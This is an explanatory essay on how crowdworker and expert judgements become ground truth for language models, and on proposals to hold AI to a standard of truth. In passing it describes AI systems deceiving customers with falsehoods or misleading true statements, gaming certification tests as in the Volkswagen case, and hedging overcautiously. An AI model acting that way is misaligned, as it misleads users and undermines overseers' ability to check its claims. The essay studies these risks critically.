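# Can truth be built into AI systems? What crowdworkers and expert panels can and cannot supply

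## How human judgements become ground truth for a language model

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. To train and test these models, companies need a way to tell good answers from bad ones, so they collect answers that somebody has decided to count as correct. Engineers call these answers the ground truth. Most of them come from people, who make mistakes, disagree, and sometimes answer when they do not know.

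Whether human judgements can build truth into a model depends a good deal on who supplies them. Many come from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Others come from panels of experts. An organiser may pool the experts' views by the Delphi method, in which the panel answers questions anonymously over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

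### From the field to the data set

"Ground truth" once referred to observations made on the ground to check remote sensing, the measurement of the earth's surface from aircraft or satellites. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traces the expression to American military reconnaissance. It appears in CIA documents from early 1964, one of which explains it in a footnote, and the earliest known civilian use dates from 1965.

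Hoffer (1971) wrote in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing* that the term "ground truth" had already "fallen into disfavor", partly because errors in collection had made some of the data false. He preferred "surface observations". His laboratory at Purdue University identified crops from the air, and its staff walked the fields to record species, row width and the state of the plants. Even when the observer made no error, poor timing could spoil the comparison between ground and aerial data. In the laboratory's work on water temperature, a two-hour gap between the surface reading and the flight overhead was critical.

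The term "ground truth" survived and moved into computing. Woodhouse counted about 6,100 remote-sensing articles since 1965 with the term in the title, abstract or keywords, against more than 22,000 in computer science and engineering. Tollmann (2024) reports in *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture* that, for the computing sense, the *Oxford English Dictionary* cites a 1977 source that used an image as the standard of comparison. Tollmann argues that the "ground" became a metaphor with machine learning, since nobody goes back to the earth's surface to check.

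Current definitions of ground truth differ on whether it must match reality. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as "Reality", the thing that actually happened. Its example is a model that predicts whether a first-year student will graduate within six years, which can be checked once six years have passed. The AI vocabulary of the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2022) defines ground truth as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data, and a note adds that this value need not match the real world.

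For language models, ground truth means the answers a developer treats as correct when training or scoring a model, whether or not they are true. A label is one judgement of one item, such as "true", "false" or "answer A is better", and a labeller is whoever gives it.

Errors in the ground truth are hard to detect when a model is tested against that same ground truth. Issues in Science and Technology's *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* describes how computer scientists usually build an algorithm with one part of the human-annotated answers and evaluate it on another. A mistake that labellers make consistently will appear in both parts. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) points out that researchers usually assume their reference data are perfect, that they rarely are, and that measured accuracy can then differ greatly from real accuracy. For example, if an answer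 key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95, while one that has learned the key's errors scores 100.

### One question, three ways in

The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made it. One of the paper's sample prompts is a short quiz that ends with "What is the capital of California?" The correct answer is Sacramento. A standard of correctness can reach the model at three points.

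Human judgement first enters through the training text. GPT-3 was trained on a broad collection of internet writing to give a high probability to whichever word came next. After "the capital of California is", that word is mostly "Sacramento", so the model learns to favour it. Where a writer put "Los Angeles", the same training treats "Los Angeles" as the right continuation. Nobody has labelled or checked the text at this stage. This does little harm for state capitals, because most people who write about them get them right. The text is a worse guide to the truth wherever a popular misconception appears more often than its correction.

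To make InstructGPT, OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that labellers had written, using about 13,000 prompts. Next came preference training, which trains a model towards answers that labellers prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Each labeller ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a labeller would prefer and to give any answer a score. In the last step, InstructGPT answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. OpenAI trained it towards high-scoring answers, using the reward model's estimates of labellers' preferences in place of the labellers' own judgements.

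For the California question, a labeller who knows the answer will rank "Sacramento" above "Los Angeles". But the labeller may also have to rank a bare "Sacramento" against a friendly paragraph about Sacramento, and that choice has nothing to do with truth. Helpfulness can also conflict with truth. For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so under these instructions a more helpful answer could rank above a more accurate one. For the final evaluations, they reversed the order and asked for truthfulness and harmlessness first, since these were what they "really care about".

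Tests are the last way that human judgements become ground truth. Whoever writes a test decides which answer counts as correct, called the reference answer, and the model earns a point if its reply matches. For the capital of California, the reference answer is "Sacramento", which nobody disputes. Ouyang and colleagues used a harder test, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and had people rate the replies. They report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although their smallest model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Human feedback can evidently make a model more accurate, at least where labellers can see the error.

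These tests measure whether what a model says is true (truthfulness), not whether it says what it believes (honesty). Ouyang and colleagues did not measure honesty because they had no way to tell what the model believed.

### Whose judgements they were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They were closer to temporary staff than to crowdworkers, because the researchers trained them, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. About three quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues call the group "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or be affected by them.

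The researchers' own judgement also shaped the model, through the contractors they chose and the instructions they gave them. They selected contractors partly by how often the candidates agreed with them, with a soft cut-off at 75%. When someone asks what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT's answer is that there are too many unpredictable factors to say, and it mentions only further down that the pumpkin may break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging comes partly from their instruction to labellers to reward epistemic humility.

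Even after screening and training, the labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main explanation. To save money, most comparisons went to a single contractor, whose preference became the ground truth for that item. As a result, little of the disagreement was visible in the training data.

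By 2026, developers were also paying specialists such as doctors and programmers and using other models for part of the judging. Where a computer could check an answer, as with code or a formal proof, they trained on the result of the check.

### Fit with the facts, and agreement

People can mean at least two things when they call an answer true: that it fits the facts, which philosophers call correspondence, or, more loosely, that informed people agree on it. The two coincide for the capital of California, but they can differ. The state's constitution names Sacramento, so if all 40 contractors had written "Los Angeles", they would all have been wrong despite agreeing. A label records the answer one person gave, based on particular instructions and whatever they happened to know. Many labels together show how far people agree. Inferring the facts from that agreement requires assuming that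 these people were in a position to know, which the labels themselves cannot confirm. Sometimes the assumption is very safe. Google's example of whether a student graduates is safer still, because the developer can consult the university's records instead of asking people what they think.

### Why labellers disagree

Disagreement between annotators is the only warning sign visible in the labels themselves. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) lists sources of disagreement ranging from inattention to cultural differences. Four causes matter most here, and they need different remedies.

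Some disagreement is simply error. Högberg and colleagues mention radiologists who assess the same image differently on different occasions. If a doctor finds a tumour in a scan on Monday and none in the same scan on Friday, at least one reading is wrong, even if we don't know which. More readings will help, as long as the readers do not all make the same mistake.

An ambiguous question can have two correct answers. OpenAI's instructions warned labellers that "the president" need not mean the president of the United States. If asked who the president is, labellers in Manila and Chicago may give different names and both be right. Naming the country in the question would fix this, while a majority vote would only reflect where most of the labellers live.

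The evidence for a label may also be missing. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used data set that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. It was based on a field guide that listed the edibility of some species as unknown. One labeller might infer from similar species that these were edible, but the data set's creators labelled them all poisonous as a precaution. This is sensible advice for people picking mushrooms. However, the data set does not record which species were doubtful, so a model trained on it learns to treat them as if they were known to be poisonous.

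The remaining cause of disagreement among labellers is a difference in standards or values. OpenAI's sample prompts include the question "Who was the best human who ever lived?" in the same category as a question about the capital of California. Two labellers could agree on every biographical fact and still name different people. Standards also differ for factual answers. One labeller might mark "about 300,000 kilometres per second" as a correct speed of light while another wants the exact figure, even though both understand the physics.

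All four kinds of disagreement look the same in a spreadsheet of labels, where two people have simply given different answers. OpenAI's 72.6% agreement rate doesn't show how much of the remaining 27.4% belongs to each kind.

### Agreement beyond chance

The raw percentage of agreement can also overstate how reliable labellers are, because people who answer at random will sometimes agree. Suppose two labellers each mark statements "true" 90% of the time without reading them. Both say "true" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the statements and both say "false" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%.

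The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It takes the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the two raters above do read the statements and agree on 90% of them, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, so their agreement is less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

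Correcting for chance can also make a lower agreement rate compare more favourably. If the InstructGPT comparisons are treated as a choice between two answers, with no ties and each position winning half the time, chance agreement is 50%. The observed agreement of 72.6% then gives a kappa of about 0.45, nearly the same as for the raters who agreed 90% of the time. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how lopsided the labels are.

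Kappa measures agreement between labellers, correcting only for the agreement expected by chance. It does not compare their labels with the right answers, so two labellers who learned the same mistakes from the same schoolbook can score a perfect 1.

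## The view that AI can be held to a standard of truth

Agreement among labellers cannot guarantee truth, but some researchers think society can require AI systems to tell the truth even while people disagree about a great deal. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) makes the most detailed case for this view.

They worried about systems that choose statements for their effect. If a company trains an AI salesperson on sales figures alone, the training favours whatever statements lead to sales, true or false. Such a system could tell each of a million customers a different falsehood without anyone at the company intending it. Laws against lying often require an intention to deceive, which makes them hard to apply here.

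Evans and colleagues use a deliberately simple idea of truth, in which the statement "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. They leave further questions about what truth is to philosophers.

### Truthful and honest

Evans and colleagues put the distinction between truthfulness and honesty into symbols, and add a third term, "undeluded", for a system that believes only what is true. For every statement S:

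- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)
- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)

The arrow means that if the left side holds, so does the right. A system that is both honest and undeluded must therefore be truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods. A system that never states or believes anything meets all three definitions, so developers also have to require that the system be useful.

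Evans and colleagues prefer a standard of truthfulness to one of honesty, mainly because outsiders can check whether a statement is true. Honesty might seem the more reasonable demand, since we don't usually call people liars for being mistaken. But testing for it requires finding out what the system believes, and in 2021 it was unclear whether a model like GPT-3 had beliefs at all. A developer could also escape an honesty rule by building a system nobody could interpret.

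An honesty rule also has a loophole. Suppose a company trains a system to sell a food supplement, rewarding it for sales and penalising it for stating anything it does not believe. The system could meet both conditions if training made it believe the supplement works, whether or not it does. A truth rule avoids this problem because an investigator would check the system's claims by studying the supplement, whatever the system believes.

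### Negligent falsehoods

Nobody could enforce a ban on all falsehoods, because nobody knows what they all are. Evans and colleagues therefore propose penalising only "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems at the time could feasibly have recognised as such. The first condition is needed because society is often unsure what is false, and the second because a system may have had no way of knowing.

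If a railway changes its timetable at noon without telling anyone, an AI system that gives the old departure time five minutes later has made a false statement, but not a negligent one. If the railway had published the new timetable a week earlier, the same answer would be negligent. The system's reasons for making the statement don't affect whether it is negligent.

A judge could decide what was feasible by comparing systems. Evans and colleagues imagine an AI system that sells hats and tells customers they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one part of it, UVB. The statement is negligent if almost all similar systems would have given a much more accurate answer or replied "I don't know." The judge ignores how capable the system itself is, because otherwise a company could excuse itself by deploying a weak one. But the comparison fails if every company in the trade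 has the same incentive to let its system exaggerate.

Their alternative is to score each statement for accuracy from 0 to 1. Evaluators with all the information now available give one score, and a group of benchmark AI systems gives another. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a statement that the evaluators score at 0.1 and the benchmark systems at 0.2 is negligent. If the benchmark systems had scored it at 0.8, it would still probably be false, but there would be no penalty because good AI systems of the day would have missed the error. As the benchmark systems improve, they will catch more errors, and the standard will rise.

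Evans and colleagues want penalties to rise steeply for the worst falsehoods. They suggest weighting each statement by (1 − accuracy)^a, where a higher a puts more emphasis on severe cases. If a is 1, two statements with an accuracy of 0.5 weigh as much as one complete falsehood. If a is 4, it takes sixteen of them.

### Questions the judges cannot settle

A standard of truth does not need an answer to every question. *Truthful AI* gives the example of whether minimum wage laws raise unemployment, a question on which people confidently contradict one another without obvious error. Judges who cannot settle the question can still penalise overconfidence. They would treat a flat statement that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment as negligent, and presumably also a flat statement that it does. A system could still say that such laws do not seem to reduce employment much in most places,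 provided it added that many people interpret the evidence differently.

An AI system can be overconfident even when it states its conclusion as a probability. Evans and colleagues give the example of a system that claims to have weighed all the evidence and found that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. The system expresses uncertainty about God's existence without allowing for errors in its own reasoning.

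Many established facts are relevant to open questions. A system that takes no side on the minimum wage can still report what surveys of economists have found and summarise the main arguments. Evans and colleagues compare such a system to a knowledgeable journalist anyone can question.

Evans and colleagues would allow AI systems to dissent even on settled matters. A system could say that the earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. This protects unpopular ideas that turn out to be right, but it could also fill every answer with caveats. They expect users to find that irritating and to choose systems that hedge less, which gives developers a reason to limit the caveats.

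### Judges before and after release

Evans and colleagues propose two kinds of institution to apply the standard. A certifier would test a whole system before its release, and an adjudicator would rule on individual statements that people challenge afterwards.

The certifier would need extensive access to the system and some assurance that the company later released the same one. Evans and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. The certifier would also need many test questions, because a system that states a negligent falsehood once in a thousand answers can easily answer a few hundred questions without stating one.

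A system can have a good record on average and still tell a serious lie. A system is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the claims it rates as 90% likely are true. Evans and colleagues describe a system that assigns 90% to ten claims, nine clearly true and one clearly false. The system is perfectly calibrated, but a customer could be about to spend their savings on the basis of the false claim.

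An adjudicator would need a record of each disputed statement and its context. Since full investigations are expensive, Evans and colleagues suggest several levels of review. Cheap software would screen mildly suspicious statements, and the hardest cases would go to a panel of experts or a jury of ordinary people, who would have time to learn about the subject. Developers would train the software to predict what a full investigation would conclude. Companies could present evidence in their own defence, and many rulings would remain provisional.

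This arrangement works only if the judges understand the subject at least as well as the system does. In 2021, Evans and colleagues could write that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question. They expected this to change, and in some fields it is no longer safe to assume. Judges in those fields would need help from other AI systems, and someone would first have to establish that those systems can be trusted.

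### TruthfulQA, an early attempt to write truth down

Owain Evans also helped write TruthfulQA, the test on which OpenAI compared InstructGPT with GPT-3. Evans and colleagues quote some of GPT-3's answers to its questions, including that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that people typically use 10% of their brains.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Evans wrote all 817 questions themselves in 2021, aiming for ones that some people would answer wrongly. They tested a first batch on GPT-3 and dropped most of those it got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. For each question they supplied true and false reference answers and a source. Under their strict standard, a claim that holds only within a belief system such as astrology counted as false, though a refusal to answer counted as truthful.

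Two outside researchers checked the reference answers. One chose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions, and the other answered 250 questions without seeing the reference answers. They disagreed with the reference answers on 6% to 7% of the questions. Lin and colleagues suspected that most of these disagreements were the checkers' mistakes. Even so, a difference of a few points between two models near the top of the scale would mean little.

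TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Many of its questions were chosen because GPT-3 failed them, and the questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a recent model may score well because it saw them during training. The test did show that three people could write several hundred true answers that drew few serious objections. They managed this partly by choosing questions that good evidence could settle, so their success is weak evidence that the same could be done for disputed questions, such as the effects of the minimum wage.

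### Careless speech and a legal duty

Evans and colleagues leave open who should appoint the judges. Industry could regulate itself, governments could legislate, or a decentralised body could do it, somewhat as volunteers run Wikipedia. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, look to the law and public participation.

They worry most about small errors that only an expert would notice, a problem they call careless speech. The term covers answers to factual questions that an average user would reasonably take as true but that have at least one of several faults. An answer may contain errors, rely on a single school of thought, give no hint of uncertainty, lack references or cite sources that do not support it. It may also be strictly true but leave out vital context.

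Some of their examples are obvious errors. In December 2023, they asked Microsoft's Bing why former British prime minister Boris Johnson had been indicted. He had not been, but Bing confused him with Donald Trump, described a scandal and linked to a *Financial Times* article about both men's troubles.

Wachter and colleagues also argue that language models inherit a consensus account of truth. They say the training text is unchecked and includes jokes and fiction, and that models favor the statements that appear in it most often. When a model is right, it is because the right answer happens to be common or because human feedback has reinforced it, so they call models "incidental truth tellers". They fear that majority accounts of history will crowd out minority ones, and that the effect will grow as new models train on the output of old ones.

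This charge applies best to the first stage of training. Later stages can counter popular errors, as InstructGPT's better results on TruthfulQA suggest. Wachter and colleagues accept that fine-tuning can bring a model closer to the truth, but point out that truthfulness competes with helpfulness, harmlessness and profit. OpenAI, for example, instructed its labellers to put helpfulness first during training.

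Wachter and colleagues find few duties to tell the truth in European law, and most of those apply only to particular professions, sectors or public institutions. Defamation law deals with damage to an identifiable person, whereas careless speech harms many people gradually.

The most promising precedent they found is a German court case. In 2011, the chairman of a food supplement company sued Google because its search box suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed his name. He lost in two lower courts, but the Federal Court of Justice sided with him in 2013. The court accepted that the suggestions reflected other people's searches, but held that users expect them to have some real connection with the person named. Google did not have to filter every suggestion in advance, but once someone reported a violation, it had to prevent similar ones in future. The equivalent for a language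 model would be to correct known errors. However, the chairman won because Google had damaged his reputation, and a small error about a subject like the Roman Empire doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

Wachter and colleagues propose that companies providing language models should have a new legal duty to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their models with ground truth and draw on diverse, representative sources. They would report on this work to public institutions and civil society, and consult local stakeholders on especially contentious topics. Members of the public would take part in fine-tuning, retraining and the design of guardrails, so that companies did not oversee these alone. Wachter and colleagues welcome an OpenAI grant programme for "democratic inputs to AI", but want such schemes to be open to the public.

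Wachter and colleagues describe their account of truth as procedural, meaning it concerns how people investigate, debate and justify claims. They take their conditions for a fair discussion from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas: nobody coerces or deceives anyone, and everyone has equal standing and may object. These are good rules for a debate, but Wachter and colleagues do not explain how to choose the participants or what a company should do if they still disagree at the end. A court would need to know both to decide whether a company had done its duty.

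### Rules from developers and from Washington

Meanwhile, developers have written their own rules. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to take an objective point of view by default and, on contested questions, to describe the significant positions fairly and give more weight to those with better support. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. It also asks Claude to be balanced where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

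In its rule on assertions, Anthropic asks for honesty rather than truthfulness, so a model could follow the rule and still be wrong. On contested questions, both companies come close to what Evans and colleagues recommended. The main difference from that recommendation is that each company writes the rules, trains the model and decides whether it has complied. Because the rules are published, outsiders can at least compare the model's behaviour with them.

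On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), that allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first principle, which is similar to the position of Evans and colleagues, requires models to be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis. Models must also give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

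The neutrality principle forbids models to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The White House argues in the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), that such ideologies have made AI less accurate. According to ETO AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), the rule against partisan judgements covers only those that developers build in intentionally, and there are exceptions for national security systems. Private customers may still buy what they like. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage advising the government to be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace.

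*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), by the law firm Akin, sets out the timetable. The White House budget office had 120 days to issue guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures. The office published its guidance in December 2025, about three weeks late.

The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute in New York, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. It objected that agencies would withhold contracts from companies that did not meet the agencies' own definition of truth-seeking. The definition itself is hard to fault, but the order names only one ideology as an example of bias, so companies can infer which kind of error agencies are most likely to look for.

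### Ministries of truth

Evans and colleagues foresaw this sort of objection and mentioned the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Whoever controls the judges of AI speech influences what many people hear. A government could appoint sympathetic judges, and later judges could treat their rulings as precedent. A captured certifier might be worse than none, because people would be less wary of a system it had certified.

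Evans and colleagues propose several safeguards. Judges should rely on outside evidence rather than their own earlier rulings. Systems should remain free to contradict the judges if they make clear that they are doing so. They would also take it as a warning sign if a regulator forbade an opinion no matter how many caveats accompanied it. Evans and colleagues suggest having several independent bodies so that no single group controls them all, but concede that more bodies mean more chances for someone to capture one. They are therefore interested in decentralised arrangements such as Wikipedia and prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

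These models are less reassuring on the questions that people fight over. Wikipedia and the universities face persistent complaints of political bias. Prediction markets work best when events soon show who was right, and no event will show why one group earns less than another. A defender can reply that capture is a matter of degree, and that most of what people ask an AI system has little to do with politics. This is a good answer for questions about drug doses or computer code, but it does not help with questions about the causes of a riot, where a government would be most tempted to interfere.

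If users could choose their own certifier, no single authority would decide what counts as true. But each political camp might end up with an AI system certified to agree with it.

### True statements that mislead

Even if nobody captures the judges and they do their work well, an AI system can still deceive people without stating anything false. A car dealer who may not lie about the mileage can distract buyers from it by talking at length about the new tyres. Three AI systems could each make a defensible claim that a customer then combines with the others into a false conclusion. If a system is plainly well informed on a subject but claims to have no view, listeners may conclude that the evidence is weaker than it is. A ban on outright falsehoods could push developers' systems towards these subtler methods, just as users were learning to trust them more.

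Evans and colleagues are aware of the gap. They would like systems to avoid misleading people in any way, which they call broad truthfulness, but they think this is too vague for judges to apply consistently. Their standard does take some account of the listener, since they would weight each reading of a statement by how likely listeners are to adopt it. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. If 90% of listeners think of height, the statement scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

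The main remedy Evans and colleagues propose, which they call truthfulness amplification, is to ask more questions. A customer could ask the dealer's system whether a day of independent research would change their mind about the car. If the system wrongly answers no, it has stated a falsehood that an adjudicator can penalise. This depends on the customer thinking to ask, although a certifier could routinely ask such questions before the system is released.

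Wachter and colleagues cover more misleading truths by counting incomplete answers as careless speech. But every answer leaves something out, so someone has to decide which omissions matter. The dealer's customer may care about safety, and another customer about fuel costs. A rule broad enough to cover misleading truths gives its judges more discretion, and so more of the power that makes people fear a ministry of truth.

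### What the majority believes

Critics also say that "true" will come to mean whatever most people believe. A certifier in 1600 would probably have approved a system that recommended bloodletting and penalised one that flatly rejected it. Evans and colleagues are open to this criticism because they write that the most important settled questions are those that are uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate them thoroughly.

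They can reply that they count only investigators, who have to look at evidence, and not everyone with an opinion. Their standard also allows for the investigators to be wrong. Because it permits dissent, it can correct its mistakes as long as someone is willing to dissent. In 1600, a system could have said that bloodletting seemed to weaken patients, although nearly every physician disagreed, and the judges could have changed their ruling as evidence accumulated.

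Companies may not be willing to hold their models to a standard of truth. If almost all of a company's customers hold a comforting false belief, the company has little to gain from a model that contradicts them. The errors may also spread, because a model that has to be consistent must distort related facts to fit the false belief. No rule on caveats prevents this, because the pressure comes from customers rather than from the judges.

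Wachter and colleagues face a version of the same difficulty. They object to models that turn truth into "a question of frequency and majority opinion", yet they want a democratic process to help fix this. If the participants vote, the majority decides. If they instead publish every view with its supporting evidence, users learn more but still have to judge for themselves. Wachter and colleagues prefer a plurality of views, which suits questions with several reasonable answers, but a user who asks about Boris Johnson's indictment needs to be told that there wasn't one.

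## The view that every ground truth is a human construction

A standard of truth requires something to compare an AI system's statements with. Court records can be used to check a claim that Boris Johnson was indicted, but developers score most systems against a data set that people made. Högberg and colleagues argue that people construct every ground truth, and that different choices would have produced different "correct" answers for the same task. Their paper covers machine learning in general, and most of its examples are image classifiers, which sort pictures or parts of pictures into categories.

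### The choices behind a data set

Högberg and colleagues distinguish four choices: where, when and whom to observe; which features to record; who defines the categories; and who assigns items to them.

The choice of what to observe can fix a label before anyone looks at the item. Wagstaff, one of the paper's three authors, also worked on a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars. The researchers counted a crater as fresh only if they had an earlier image of the spot without it and a later one with it. If no spacecraft had photographed the spot before the impact, they would label a crater from last year "not fresh", even if it looked new.

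Choices about what to record can outlast the reasons for them. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used since the 1990s to train and compare classifiers. Its creators shrank the images from 128 pixels square to 28 because computers at the time had little capacity. Thousands of classifiers therefore accept only images of that size, and anyone with a modern scanner has to shrink the scans to use them.

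Even when categories look fixed, people may interpret them differently. Two hospitals can use the same diagnosis in slightly different ways, so a data set that pools their records mixes two meanings under one name.

### Measurement, experts, crowds and synthetic data

Högberg and colleagues find such choices in all four sources they compare. Even in direct measurement, which looks the least open to opinion, somebody chooses the instrument, where to put it and how often to read it, all within a budget.

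Experts supply labels where the task needs specialist training, as in medicine. Developers tend to treat the expert as an oracle who is always right or as a sensor that records without interpreting. Högberg and colleagues mention neurologists who spent hours painting regions onto images of brain slices. Developers then treated their outlines as ground truth.

Crowdworkers are cheaper than expert panels. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries helped build ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that contributed to large advances in AI. They checked whether each picture contained a given thing, and a picture was included if enough of them agreed. The creators assumed that people from very different backgrounds would see the same things in a photograph. That assumption is safer when workers are identifying bicycles than when they are identifying emotions.

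Synthetic data come from a computer program. For example, researchers have inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans to test whether software and people can find them. Nobody disputes where these nodules are, because the researchers put them there. But the researchers had to choose what a nodule looks like, and if the artificial ones are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate how well software and people find real nodules.

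Offenhuber (2025) argues in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* that the quality of synthetic data now depends on what the data do rather than what they represent. Developers sometimes train a model on improbable or even impossible scenes instead of lifelike ones, because the variety helps it cope with real scenes. They still need real data to find out whether the training worked. In one of Offenhuber's examples, researchers train a model on artificial images of rare brain tumours and then measure how well it recognises real tumours. Offenhuber concludes that the trained model, and no longer the data, is what has to match reality.

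### Fourteen kinds of ground, or five

The choice of categories can raise a model's score substantially. The European Space Agency plans to send the rover Rosalind Franklin to Mars, and researchers wanted to map ground that might be hazardous to it. Högberg and colleagues report that a classifier with 14 terrain types reached 74% accuracy, and that a new one trained on five broader types reached 92%. In their view, nobody can say which ground truth is right without knowing how it will be used. Mission planners would have to decide how much accuracy they need and which distinctions they can do without.

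The Mars team describes the experiment a little differently. In *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE*, Barrett, Balme, Woods and colleagues (2020) say they labelled about 1,500 squares of satellite imagery, each 128 metres across, and trained a model to classify the rest. They report both figures for the same final run of the model, first with the full list of types and then with similar types grouped. For each type, they divided the number of pixels that both the model and the labellers assigned to it by the number that either assigned to it. The figures are averages of these ratios over the types, not plain accuracy.

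Suppose the labellers mark 100 pixels as smooth bedrock and 100 as fractured bedrock, and the model mistakes 20 of each for the other. For each type, the model and the labellers agree on 80 pixels, and at least one of them applies the label to 120, so the score is 80/120, or 67%. If the team merges the two types into "bedrock", the score rises to 100%, even though the model's predictions haven't changed. Most of the real model's confusion was between similar types of ground like these.

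Barrett and colleagues also examined a sample of locations. The model was correct for 53% of them at the scale of single pixels and for 72% when the team considered the surrounding landscape as a whole. With the types grouped, it was correct for 88%. The rover's drivers can learn very little from any of these figures without knowing the scale used and whether the types were grouped.

### The missing third category

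The mushroom data set described earlier, whose creators labelled species of unknown edibility as poisonous, shows how merging categories can destroy information. The repository page, UCI's *Mushroom*, describes 8,124 hypothetical samples from 23 species. The page mentions the merger, but users cannot undo it from the data because the 22 recorded features, such as smell and spore colour, do not include the species.

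A larger successor, UCI's *Secondary Mushroom Dataset*, has 61,069 hypothetical mushrooms from 173 species, and its poisonous class also includes those of unknown edibility.

The precaution suits people deciding what to eat, but a toxicologist choosing species to test needs the list of untested ones, which the merger removed. The merger also distorts scores, because a model that correctly labelled an untested species harmless would lose marks.

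### Situated reliability

Högberg and colleagues propose describing a model or data set as reliable only within a given context, rather than in general. They call this situated reliability. It is a way of describing results and adds no new metric. In the Mars case, a developer would say that the model scored 92% on broad terrain types in satellite images of two Martian sites, rather than calling it "92% accurate".

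MRI research provides an example of what happens when nobody states the context. Some public collections of MRI scans had gone through processing that made the scans easier to work with, but the documentation didn't mention it. When researchers applied a model developed on such data to newly collected scans, its performance dropped by 47%.

Situated reliability suits a classifier with a single task. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot that people consult about recipes, homework and chest pains, because its developer can't list the contexts of use in advance. Högberg and colleagues discuss language models only briefly.

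### Several standards in one voice

A language model also combines several standards of correctness, and its answers rarely show which one took priority. InstructGPT learned first from what people commonly write, which is a kind of consensus, and then from labellers who rewarded answers both for matching the facts and for being helpful.

These standards can conflict. "Two plus two equals" should end in "four", but people often quote the "five" of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, so a model that only continues text might write "five". Someone who asks what happens after a mirror breaks may want physics or folklore. Whichever standard the model follows, the user sees one confident answer, with no sign of the many writers, labellers and company instructions that shaped it.

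This is a good reason to distrust the tone of an answer, but it doesn't show that the standards are equally good or that nobody can separate them again. A model can say without contradiction that two plus two is four in arithmetic and that the Party's answer in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is five.

### The consensus trap

Majority voting hides a different kind of variety. Suppose five people judge whether a message is abusive and two say yes. The data set will record "not abusive", just as it would if nobody had objected. If those two belong to the group the message insults, they may have understood it best. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer can raise standard measures of agreement by removing the people who dissent, and that the developer then mistakes the resulting agreement for quality. They also argue that the majority's verdict typically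 reflects a Western, white and male perspective.

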